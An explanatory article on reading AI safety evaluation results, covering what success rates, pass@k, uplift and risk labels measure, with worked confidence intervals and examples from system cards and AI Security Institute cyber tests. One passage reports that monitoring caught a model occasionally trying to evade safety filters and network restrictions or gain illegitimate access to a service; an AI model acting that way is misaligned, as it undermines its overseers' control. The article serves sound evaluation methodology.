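# What the numbers and labels in AI safety evaluations can and cannot support

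## What does a result in an AI safety report claim?

AI safety evaluations test AI models for abilities and behaviour that could cause serious harm, and test the protections that developers put around the models. Developers publish many of the results in system cards, which are reports released with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language model Claude Opus 5 is more than 190 pages long and covers help with chemical and biological weapons, hacking, responses to harmful requests, and ordinary skills such as coding and mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has chapters on jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads) and whether the models obey restrictions.

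Results in AI safety reports often appear as attack-success rates, pass@k scores, uplift ratios, effect sizes, or labels such as "High" or "very low". To interpret any of them, a reader has to know who ran the test, what the model had to do, and what counted as success.

Developers do most of the testing themselves. Anthropic ran most of the Opus 5 evaluations in-house, while the UK government's AI Security Institute tested how well the model could attack simulated computer networks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as a guide for independent evaluators, such as universities and the non-profit METR. NIST, the US standards agency, drafted its own guidance because consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge", as it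 wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) responds to that draft with findings from academics who study the reliability of AI agents. Until such practices settle, two reports can use the same word for different measurements, so readers have to check how each report defines it.

A result also depends on which version of the model the evaluators tested. During training, Anthropic keeps a "helpful-only" version without any safeguards, and some tests use it. Unless the card states otherwise, its figures come from the final version with safeguards in place. Outsiders can test the unprotected version of a closed model only if the developer grants access.

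### Tasks, attempts and graders

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, describes the parts of a test. A task, also called a test item, is a single problem with defined inputs and a criterion for success, such as fixing a bug or breaking into a simulated network. An attempt, or trial, is one try by the model at a task. Evaluators often run several attempts at each task because a model's output varies from one run to the next. A grader decides whether each attempt succeeded.

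The grader can be a program, another AI model or a person. Programs are fast and give the same verdict every time, but they may reject a good solution that doesn't match the expected pattern. A model can grade free text, but its verdicts vary and evaluators need to calibrate them against those of human experts, who are slow and expensive.

What a result shows depends largely on what the grader checks. An AI agent that books flights may finish by saying "Your flight has been booked", but Anthropic defines the outcome as whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. A grader that checks only the agent's message can pass an agent that booked nothing. A grader can also fail an agent that served the customer well. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the one the test's designers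 had in mind.

A score of zero on a dangerous task is less reassuring than it looks. Anthropic warns that when a leading model fails all of a hundred attempts at a task, the task is usually broken.

Even with sound tasks and graders, evaluators have to choose what to count. Suppose a model makes four attempts at each of 50 tasks and succeeds in 120 of the 200 attempts. Its success rate per attempt is 60%. If the successes are spread over 45 tasks, the model solved 90% of the tasks at least once. If it succeeded all four times on only 10 tasks, it solved 20% of the tasks every time. All three percentages correctly describe the same 200 attempts.

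### Capability, tendency, safeguards and risk

A result may concern a model's capability, tendency, safeguard strength or risk. Capability is what the model achieves when testers try to draw out its best performance. Tendency, which evaluators also call propensity, is how the model behaves when nobody pushes it toward or away from a behavior. Safeguard strength is how well refusals, filters and monitoring withstand a user who tries to get past them. Risk is how much harm is likely once people use the model in the world.

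The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science treats tests of capability, propensity and safeguards as separate kinds of evaluation. Another kind, the human uplift study, measures how much better people do with an AI system than with the status quo, such as internet search. The EU's code of practice makes a similar distinction. It requires developers to consider propensities, such as a tendency to hallucinate, as well as capabilities, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

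All four objects appear within two pages of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the successor to Opus 5. On capability, Anthropic treats the model as able to give significant help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones. On tendency, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in a comparison of agents. On safeguards, Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in its cyber testing. On risk, it rates the chance of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) as low.

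These four results are compatible, but none of them follows from the others. They seem contradictory if read as four measurements of one thing, "safety". The low refusal rate, for instance, comes from tests without the additional safeguards that Anthropic applies in production, so it describes the model's own behavior. It doesn't show how many malicious requests would get through the finished product.

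Anthropic's test of whether Opus 5 could run a covert influence campaign shows why evaluators separate capability from tendency. The released version refused, while the helpful-only version took part but fell well short of the skill that an autonomous operation would need. Testing only the released version would have shown that the model declines such work, but not how well it could do it.

Risk differs from the other three because no test measures it directly. Somebody has to infer it from what the model can do, how well the safeguards hold, and who is likely to try what. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 shows these steps. The company concedes that it is hard to be fully confident whether the model passes its threshold for help with known weapons, a capability level it defined in advance. It treats the model as if it did, applies protections such as real-time filters and controls on who may bypass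 them, and concludes that the remaining catastrophic risk is "low but still not negligible". Here "low" is a judgement about capability and protections together, not a low score on a biology test.

### From what happened to which is better

Suppose a new jailbreak method succeeds in 65% of cases against some model, and an older method in 40%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses a drug trial with the same numbers to explain what anyone may conclude from this. Researchers randomly assign patients to a new treatment or the standard one. After three years, 65% of the patients on the new treatment are alive, compared with 40% on the standard one.

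That is a descriptive claim about what the researchers observed in these patients. It is equally true whether each group had 20 patients, with 13 survivors in one and 8 in the other, or 2,000 patients.

An inferential claim is that the new treatment would also keep more people alive in the wider population of patients. To support this claim, the researchers need a difference in survival too large to attribute to chance, and participants who resemble the patients doctors would give the treatment to.

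Calling the new treatment better is an evaluative claim, and it also requires the premise that three-year survival is the right measure. Someone who accepts that the drug prolongs life may still deny that it is better, because it has side effects, is expensive or is hard to get, and data from more patients would not settle that disagreement.

Statisticians call the 65% that the study produced an estimate. The target quantity (in statistics, the estimand) is the survival rate in the whole population, which nobody observes directly. People who compare two results usually want to compare the target quantities, using the estimates as evidence, so the target quantities have to be comparable. If the researchers had compared two-year survival on the new drug with three-year survival on the old one, no sample size would have made the comparison valid. Chouldechova and colleagues think such a mismatch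 is unlikely in any reasonable medical study but common in published comparisons of attacks on AI models.

An evaluation of an attack on a model estimates a quantity defined by what counts as success, the population of harmful requests, and the conditions under which the attacker works. If a report leaves any of these unspecified, readers can't tell exactly what its estimate measures.

The same gap exists in ordinary benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026 separates benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, its performance on the larger pool of similar questions. NIST's statisticians analyzed results from 22 language models. On a benchmark of hard science questions, they found wider confidence intervals for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy, because the questions in the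 set are only a sample. Some pairs of models may therefore differ clearly on these questions even though the data do not establish a difference on questions of that kind in general. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes a review of 445 articles on benchmarks and notes that many comparisons lack the uncertainty analysis that strong claims would need.

The Opus 5 card reports that Anthropic monitored the model's use inside the company and caught occasional attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions and, more rarely, attempts to gain illegitimate access to a service. These attempts made up less than 0.01% of the monitored completions (individual model outputs).

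The reported rate describes the completions that Anthropic monitored and the attempts that its monitoring caught. Inferring a similar rate among customers requires assuming that they give the model similar work and that the monitoring missed little. Whether the rate is acceptable is a separate question. A rate below 0.01% still allows almost 100,000 attempts in a billion completions, and how serious they are depends on what each could have led to. Anthropic also says that the attempts served the user's task and no independent goal of the model's, which is relevant to judging whether the rate is acceptable.

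### Validity

A confidence interval accounts for chance, but it cannot correct for a test that measures the wrong thing. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately silly rule that counts a response as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus". The rule is precise and any two graders would agree on every case, but it has nothing to do with safety.

A number is valid if it measures what people take it to measure. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) ties validity to the claim that someone wants to make. In one of its examples, an AI system solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the measurement is its score of 75%. Someone might claim from this score that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook. This is plausible because the problems call on related techniques, and anyone can check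 it by giving the system the textbook questions. The score gives much weaker support to the claim that the system has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert, because reasoning also includes common sense and adaptability, and olympiad problems provide little evidence of either.

Textbook accuracy is what the authors call a criterion, something that one can observe directly. Mathematical reasoning is a construct, an abstract ability that one can reach only through indicators. The evidence that a claim needs depends on which of the two it is about:

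- If the claim concerns the very thing that the test measured, the tasks must cover the relevant cases (content validity) and the result must hold in other settings (external validity).
- If it concerns a different criterion, the score must also agree with that criterion or predict it (criterion validity).
- If it concerns a construct, the test must capture that ability and not some other, such as memory (construct validity).

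Another kind of validity, consequential validity, concerns what happens when people act on the score. This matters in Europe, where the AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for deciding which models carry systemic risk and so face heavier duties.

On this view, validity belongs to the claims drawn from a test, so "is the test valid?" is a badly formed question. Salaudeen and colleagues quote the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who wrote in 1955: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Some measurement theorists instead treat validity as a property of the test itself. The claim-centred view is more useful to a reader of system cards, because a flawed test can still support a modest claim. For example, a score may be good evidence that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in chemistry, even if it proves nothing about general reasoning.

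Results from trials with human participants need the same care. When some participants work with an AI model, their scores may rise because the model writes fluently or does part of the task for them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a guide to such trials, warns that higher scores do not by themselves show any gain in human ability.

### What each form counts

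The five recurring forms differ in what evaluators count and in what they set the count against.

| Form of result | What evaluators count or assess | What they divide it by or compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Attack-success rate | Attack goals, or in some reports single attacks, that a grader counts as achieved | All the goals, or all the attacks, that they tried |
| pass@k | Tasks that the model solves in at least one of k attempts (for pass^k, in all k) | All tasks in the set |
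| Uplift ratio | The result of the group that worked with the model | The result of a control group, usually with the internet alone |
| Effect size | The difference between the results of two groups | Nothing, if it stays in raw units; otherwise the spread of the scores |
| Risk label | No single count: the developer weighs the evidence as a whole | A threshold that the developer defined in advance, or a scale of words such as "low" and "very low" |

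## How far can a success rate move by chance?

Most of the forms in the table are based on a count of successes, which would usually change if the evaluators repeated the test. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, are a good example because the counts are small and public.

The AI Security Institute built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". A complete attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and that no earlier model had completed it. In May, the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint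 (a later saved version of the same model) completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10.

This does not establish that the success rate doubled within a month, because ten attempts are a small sample of all the attempts that a checkpoint could make at this network. The target quantity is the success rate over all of those attempts. A 95% confidence interval indicates how far the observed rate may be from the target quantity. If the test were repeated many times and an interval computed each time, 95% of the intervals would contain the target quantity.

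### The normal interval and the Wilson interval

The textbook formula for a success rate is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed rate and $n$ the number of attempts. The square root is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the target quantity. For 3 of 10 the standard error is 14.5 percentage points, and the interval runs from 2% to 58%.

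With only ten trials, the formula can give nonsensical intervals. For 2 successes out of 10, the lower limit is −5%. For 0 out of 10, the standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that ten failures are enough to rule out any chance of success. This happens because the formula computes the standard error from the observed rate, and ten identical results have no spread. The bootstrap, a popular alternative that repeatedly redraws samples from the observed results, gives the same interval because redrawing from ten failures can only produce ten failures.

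The statistician Edwin Wilson published a better interval in 1927. It keeps every candidate for the true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, and it computes the standard error from the candidate instead of from the observation. Solving for the two limits gives

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z=1.96$$

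For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the limits are 11% and 60%. A reader can check the lower limit by hand. If the true rate were 11%, the standard error would be about 10 percentage points, and the observed 30% would be just under two standard errors above that rate.

| Successes | Normal interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 28% |
| 2 of 10 | −5% to 45% | 6% to 51% |
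| 3 of 10 | 2% to 58% | 11% to 60% |
| 6 of 10 | 30% to 90% | 31% to 83% |
| 30 of 100 | 21% to 39% | 22% to 40% |
| 0 of 100 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% |

Statisticians who work on AI evaluation disagree about how much this matters. Several recent guides recommend the normal formula, which relies on the central limit theorem. This theorem says that the average of many independent observations approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should not use the formula with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated 80,000 small evaluations with known true rates and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the 95% normal intervals did so 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one, which starts by treating every rate between 0% and 100% as equally likely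 and updates on the results. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the Bayesian interval is 11% to 61%, practically the same as Wilson's.

The 2.5-point shortfall is an average over true rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and the normal interval misses the true rate most often near the ends of that range. With 100 attempts and a true rate of 50%, it covers the true rate about 94% of the time. If the true rate is 2%, coverage drops to about 87%, because in 13% of repetitions no attempt succeeds and the interval contains only zero. Wilson's interval still covers a true rate of 2% about 95% of the time. The normal formula extends easily to differences between models and to groups of related questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept it for benchmarks with thousands of questions. But it does worst at rates near 0% or 100%, which are common in tests of dangerous capabilities and of safeguards.

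Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also warns against bootstrap intervals for small evaluations, and his software reports no statistics below 15 test items. If the same minimum applied to repeated attempts, the institute's ten would be too few for any interval. That seems too strict, because an interval from 11% to 60%, though wide, still makes a true rate of 1% or 90% hard to believe.

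### Three of ten against six of ten

The Wilson intervals for the two Mythos checkpoints, 11–60% and 31–83%, overlap a good deal. Fisher's exact test compares the counts directly. Together the checkpoints succeeded in 9 of 20 attempts. If they were equally good, the nine successes would be equally likely to fall on any nine attempts, and about 37% of the possible arrangements split the successes at least as unevenly as six to three (p = 0.37). Chance alone would often produce such a gap, so these runs do not show that the newer checkpoint is better at this attack.

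These results do not rule out an improvement, either. With so few attempts, the test was unlikely to detect anything but a very large one. Compared with 3 successes in 10, 8 in 10 would still have given a p-value of about 0.07, and it would have taken at least 9 in 10 to bring the p-value below the customary 0.05. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 30% and 60%, evaluators would need between 40 and 50 attempts with each checkpoint. This calculation is called a power analysis, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, to which the UK belongs, points evaluators to it when they choose a benchmark.

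The newer checkpoint was also the first model to complete the institute's second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The April post says that the earlier checkpoint could not complete it, but doesn't give the number of attempts. If that number was also ten, an exact test gives p of about 0.21 for the second network alone and about 0.07 for both networks combined. This makes an improvement more plausible but leaves room for doubt.

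The number of steps completed gives more information than the number of finished attacks. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Ten attempts of 32 steps are not 320 independent observations, though, because the steps form a chain, and a model that gets stuck at step 12 usually never reaches the later ones. The institute's charts shade the area between the worst and the best run. This band is not a confidence interval, because more runs can widen it but never narrow it, whereas a confidence interval tends to narrow as runs accumulate.

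All these intervals describe chance variation between attempts at one network. The institute told the model to attack and gave it access to the network at the start. The network had no active defenders or defensive tooling, and the model was not penalised for actions that would set off security alerts. In July, the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* described the network as having about 20 machines in four subnets, still without those defences. The institute concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, and says it cannot be sure about well-defended ones. A thousand attempts would give a very precise success rate for this network, but they would not show how much an alert security team would lower it.

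### No successes at all

Suppose a model fails all 100 attempts at a dangerous task (the figures are invented). Its observed success rate is 0%, but how high could its true success rate be?

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then all $n$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a run of failures would have only a 5% chance:

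$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the bound is about $3/n$, which is known as the rule of three. For 0 of 100 it gives 3%. The 3.7% in the table is higher because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

The 3% is the highest rate reasonably consistent with the data, and the true rate may well be zero. Still, the bound matters if people will use the model often. At a true rate of 3%, 1,000 attempts would produce about 30 successes on average. At a true rate of 1%, 100 attempts would all fail more than a third of the time. To claim with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, an evaluator needs about 30,000 attempts without a success.

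The derivation assumes that the attempts are independent and that success was possible, which it isn't if the task is broken. If the 100 attempts were instead ten tries at each of ten tasks, and the model can do a given task either every time or never, then the later tries at each task add no information. The evaluator has in effect seen only ten failures, and the upper bound on the share of similar tasks that the model can do rises from 3% to 26%.

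### Many attempts at few tasks

The same thing happens to success rates in the middle of the scale. A model might always solve ten tasks in a set of 20 and never solve the other ten. If evaluators run each task 50 times, they record 500 successes in 1,000 attempts. If they then treat the 1,000 results as independent, they calculate a standard error of 1.6 percentage points and report a success rate of 50%, give or take 3 points.

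Now suppose they want to know how the model would do on new tasks of the same kind. For that they have 20 observations, because the other 49 attempts at each task repeat the first. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/20}$, or about 11 points, seven times as large. Wilson's interval for 10 of 20 runs from 30% to 70%.

Most models sit somewhere between this extreme and full independence. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give a formula for the general case. With $M$ tasks drawn at random from a population of tasks, and $N$ attempts at each, the squared standard error of the average success rate is

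$$\frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\rho(1-\rho)]}{N}\right)$$

Here $\rho$ is the model's true success probability on a task, $\tau^2$ is the variance of $\rho$ across tasks, and the second term reflects the average chance variation in individual attempts. Adding tasks shrinks both terms, but adding attempts per task shrinks only the second.

Milletarì and Kundu use a toy population in which a model has a 20% chance of success on three quarters of the tasks and an 80% chance on the rest, for an average of 35%. For a set of 20 tasks, putting their numbers into the formula gives a standard error of 10.7 points with one attempt at each task, 6.5 with ten, 5.9 with fifty, and 5.8 with unlimited attempts. Fifty attempts at each of 20 tasks makes 1,000 attempts, and spreading those over 1,000 different tasks would reduce the standard error to 1.5 points.

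Whether the extra attempts were wasted depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. In the example with 20 all-or-nothing tasks, the model's success rate on exactly those tasks is 50% with no uncertainty, so even 1.6 points of uncertainty is too much. NIST's February report calls this kind of rate benchmark accuracy and distinguishes it from generalized accuracy. NIST finds that the usual standard error, computed across questions, gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy.

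Generalized accuracy can hardly be estimated for the institute's network attacks. Ten attempts at "The Last Ones" all test the same task, so they can't be used to calculate how results vary from network to network. In July the institute itself treated comparisons based on its few networks as weaker evidence than those based on its suite of shorter cyber tasks. The suite comparison used 70 tasks with five attempts at each, but only eight of the tasks were expert-level, so those 40 attempts are fairly weak evidence about expert tasks in general.

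Perfect scores on a few tasks need the same caution. The institute's suite has six tasks that would take a human expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. If the six were a random draw from tasks of that length, the share of such tasks that the model does not reliably solve could still be as high as 39%, by the exact version of the rule of three.

Questions can come in related groups, just as attempts do. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. A clustered standard error corrects for this by adding a term for every pair of results within the same group, which is positive when the two tend to succeed or fail together. In the 20-task example, this raises the standard error from the mistaken 1.6 points to the correct 11. The correction isn't enough when there are few groups.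 In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the corrected intervals for small evaluations with clustered questions contained the true value too rarely.

### Two models on the same tasks

Differences between tasks make it harder to estimate one model's success rate, but they largely cancel out when two models face the same tasks. Suppose model A solves 60 of 100 tasks and model B solves 70, with one attempt per task. If the models had worked on separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the 10-point difference would be 6.7 points. The normal interval would run from −3 to 23 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

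With shared tasks, the evaluator can compare the models' results task by task. Say both models solved 55 tasks, both failed 25, only A solved 5, and only B solved 15. Only the 20 tasks where the results differ help show which model is better. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur about 4% of the time. The interval for the difference in success rates narrows to between 1.5 and 18.5 percentage points.

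The gain from pairing depends on the same tasks being hard for both models. If A alone had solved 20 tasks and B alone 30, the totals would still be 60 and 70, but chance could easily produce a 30–20 split (p of about 0.20). Readers can't reconstruct the paired comparison from the two totals alone, so the report has to give results for each task, or at least the number of tasks that only one model solved.

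*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) suggests declaring no winner in a ranking when the models' intervals overlap. This guards against reading too much into tiny gaps, but it ignores the pairing of results by task. In both versions of the example, the Wilson intervals for 60 and 70 successes out of 100 overlap from 60% to 69%, even though the paired results favour B in one of them. Arawjo objects to judging differences by overlapping error bars and prefers an interval for the difference itself, which is better practice whenever task-level results exist.

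Pairing doesn't help compare the two Mythos checkpoints on "The Last Ones", because the fourth attempt by one has no special connection to the fourth attempt by the other. Pairing works across tasks, so the institute could use it on the suite of 70.

### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model handles repeated attempts, tasks of unequal difficulty and several AI models in one calculation. In a simple version, the log-odds of success, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, equal the AI model's ability minus the task's difficulty. The statistician assumes that the difficulties come from a common distribution, usually a bell curve, and estimates its spread together with the abilities. If a model fails a task five times out of five, its estimated chance of success on that task stays above zero, because the results on all other tasks, and those of other models on the same task, make the estimate less extreme.

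NIST applied models of this family, called generalized linear mixed models, to its data from 22 language models. The mixed models gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simple averaging, with narrower intervals. They require extra assumptions, some of which the analyst can check against the data.

They also separate differences between tasks from inconsistency on the same task. A group of language models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning questions, one about small data tables and one about formal fallacies. On the table questions, the models' results varied less when the same question was repeated, but more from one question to another, than on the fallacy questions. A second try is therefore less likely to change the result on a table question, even though the average scores are about the same.

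The AI Security Institute uses a lighter method for its cyber suite. It randomly resamples the tasks, then the runs within those tasks, and repeats this 1,000 times to see how much the result moves. Official guidance does not settle which method evaluators should use. NIST writes that no single formula fits every evaluation, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves the interpretation of results out of its guide.

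Every method here, including the hierarchical ones, assumes that the tasks tested resemble a random draw from the tasks people care about. But developers and institutes choose their tasks deliberately, and Milletarì and Kundu note that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) points out that the usual intervals also ignore variation from the wording of the prompt, the model's randomness setting, and the choice of grading model. More data makes this problem worse, because the interval shrinks around whatever value the chosen set-up produces.

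Errors by the grader, at least, can be corrected for. Suppose a grading model passes 70% of 1,000 answers. People then grade a random 100 of those answers and pass 64, while the model had passed 72 of the same 100. Subtracting the 8-point difference from 70% gives a corrected rate of 62%. The interval around that rate must be wide enough to reflect that the correction is based on only 100 answers. Arawjo recommends a refined form of this method even when the grading model agrees closely with people. In his simulations, significance tests on uncorrected scores gave too many false positives, and for many numerical measures of agreement, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

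## What does pass@k say about the first attempt?

When the AI Security Institute counts 3 successes in 10 attempts, it estimates how often a single attempt succeeds. Pass@k instead gives the share of tasks that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If a model solves a task with probability $p$ at each independent attempt, all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

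For a set of tasks, pass@k is the average of this quantity over the tasks, and pass@1 is the ordinary success rate per attempt.

Pass@k comes from research on models that write code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced OpenAI's Codex model and adopted the measure from a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues. Its test set, HumanEval, has 164 hand-written programming problems, each with unit tests that run the model's code and check its output. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100 attempts each.

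Three of the problems show where such a gain comes from. Codex solves them on a single attempt with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Averaged over the three, pass@1 is 36% and pass@100 is 80%. With 100 attempts, Codex is practically certain to solve each of the first two problems at least once, and its chance of solving the third rises from 0.5% to 39%.

### Estimating pass@k

The simplest method is to run k attempts at each task and count the tasks with at least one success. The result varies a lot from one repetition to the next, so Chen and colleagues ran more attempts than they needed (200 per problem, for values of k up to 100) and used all of them. Suppose that $c$ of the $n$ attempts at a task succeeded. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to pick $k$ of the attempts, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of these groups contain only failures. The share of groups with at least one success is

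$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

With 3 successes in 10 attempts and k = 5, there are 252 possible groups of five, of which 21 contain only failures. The pass@5 estimate is 1 − 21/252, or 0.917.

A more obvious method is to put the observed success rate of 30% into the definition, which gives 1 − 0.7⁵, or 0.832. This "plug-in" estimate is equivalent to drawing five times from the ten attempts and putting each one back before the next draw, so the chance of drawing a failure is always 7/10. Without putting them back, the chances of drawing one failure after another are 7/10, 6/9, 5/8, 4/7 and 3/6, so the chance that all five are failures is 0.083 instead of 0.168.

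If the model's true success rate were exactly 30%, pass@5 would be 83.2%, as the plug-in formula gives. But the evaluator doesn't know the true rate, and the number of successes in ten attempts varies, so the method should be right on average over many repetitions. If the true rate is $p$, any five attempts picked in advance all fail with probability $(1-p)^5$. The group method averages over all possible groups of five, so its long-run average is exactly $1-(1-p)^5$, which makes it an unbiased estimator of pass@5.

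The plug-in estimate is too low on average. At a true rate of 30% with ten attempts, it averages 76%, 7 points too low. Getting one success instead of the expected three lowers the estimate by more than getting five raises it. Chen and colleagues found that some of the shortfall remains even when n is more than five times k. A developer using the plug-in formula could therefore make a model look better just by running more attempts.

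### When k is close to n, or larger

An estimate that is right on average can still vary widely from one set of attempts to another. If k equals n, there is only one possible group of k attempts, so the estimate for a task is either 0 or 1. For example, if a model solves a task in 10% of attempts, its true pass@10 on that task is 65%. Ten attempts give an estimate of 0 about a third of the time and 1 otherwise, with a standard error of 48 percentage points. With 100 attempts, the standard error falls to 12 points.

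Averaging over tasks reduces this noise, but much of it remains when the test set is small. Hariri and colleagues ran eleven models on four sets of competition mathematics problems, with 80 attempts per problem, and checked how many attempts the ranking of the models took to settle. On one set, rankings by average accuracy needed about 27 attempts, and rankings by pass@k about 48. On two others, the pass@k rankings often did not settle. But the comparison somewhat favours average accuracy, because the reference ranking was itself based on average accuracy over all 80 attempts. A ranking by pass@8 may differ from that reference without being wrong, since one model can be better than another at eventually finding an answer but worse at finding it on the first attempt.

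If k is larger than n, the estimator is undefined, and any figure for pass@k is an extrapolation. For example, if a model attempts each task once and half the attempts succeed, it may have a 50% chance on every task, in which case pass@5 is 97%. Or it may always solve half the tasks and never solve the others, in which case pass@5 is 50%. A second attempt at each task would help tell these cases apart, but adding more tasks would not.

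Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that counts of successes in n attempts per task determine pass@k for k up to n. For larger k, the counts usually leave a range of possible values, even with unlimited tasks. Using public data with 10,000 attempts per problem, they calculated what an evaluator with only 16 attempts per problem could infer about the failure rate after 1,000 attempts. Across four combinations of model and test set, the highest failure rate compatible with the data ranged from 1.5 to more than 2,600 times the lowest.

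In Singh and Singh's data, the model solved one problem in 13 of 10,000 attempts. At that rate, 16 attempts have a 98% chance of all failing, which would look the same as an impossible problem, but 1,000 attempts have a 73% chance of at least one success. Forecasters usually predict success over more attempts than were run by assuming a shape for the distribution of success rates across tasks. Singh and Singh don't object to this, but they want such forecasts reported separately from direct estimates, along with the range that the data alone allow. This matters for safety tests whenever a misuser can make more attempts than the evaluator ran.

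### From pass@k back to pass@1

A reader who has only pass@k can still narrow down the first-attempt rate:

$$1-(1-\text{pass@}k)^{1/k}\;\le\;\text{pass@}1\;\le\;\text{pass@}k$$

The upper bound holds because a model that succeeds on its first attempt has also succeeded at least once in k.

To see where the lower bound comes from, suppose a model fails half its attempts on each of two tasks. The chance that five attempts at a task all fail is then 3%. Now suppose one task is easier and the other harder, so that the model fails 10% of attempts at one and 90% at the other. Its average first-attempt success rate is still 50%, but the chance that all five attempts fail rises from 3% to 59% on the hard task and falls from 3% to almost zero on the easy one, so the average rises to 30%.

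This happens with any uneven split, because the curve $x^k$ bends upward (Jensen's inequality). Among all models with a given pass@1, the one with the same chance of success on every task therefore has the highest pass@k, so it needs the lowest pass@1 to reach a given pass@k. For that model, $(1-\text{pass@}1)^k = 1-\text{pass@}k$, and solving for pass@1 gives the lower bound. Singh and Singh use the same inequality in the other direction, to put an upper bound on what more attempts could achieve.

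If a report gives a pass@5 of 80%, the first-attempt rate may be anywhere from 27.5% to 80%. At the bottom of the range, the model has a 27.5% chance of solving each task on any attempt, so retries help on every task. At the top, it always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest, so retries make no difference. The range widens quickly with k, as the lower bound for a pass@k of 80% falls from 55% at k = 2 to 15% at k = 10 and 1.6% at k = 100.

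We can apply the bounds to real results from SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what compiled programs do without seeing their source code. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article that relays OpenAI's results, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9% and 68.7%. From the four-attempt figures alone, a reader could infer a first-attempt rate between 70.1% and 99.2% for Astra and between 25.2% and 68.7% for Sol. These ranges don't overlap, so, chance variation aside, the reader could conclude that Astra does better on the first attempt. It is unusual for the ranges not to overlap. For example, two models with a pass@5 of 80% and 90% could be in either order at pass@1.

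Together, both figures show how often a model recovers from a failed first attempt. Given three more attempts, Astra solved 93% of the tasks it had first failed, but Sol solved only 29%. Astra's first failures were mostly bad luck, while Sol's were concentrated on tasks it can rarely solve.

The lower bound holds only if the attempts are independent. If a model sees why its last attempt failed, later attempts may succeed more often than the first, so pass@1 can be below the bound. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, warn that files or cached data left over from one attempt can also help the next, and they recommend starting every attempt from a clean environment.

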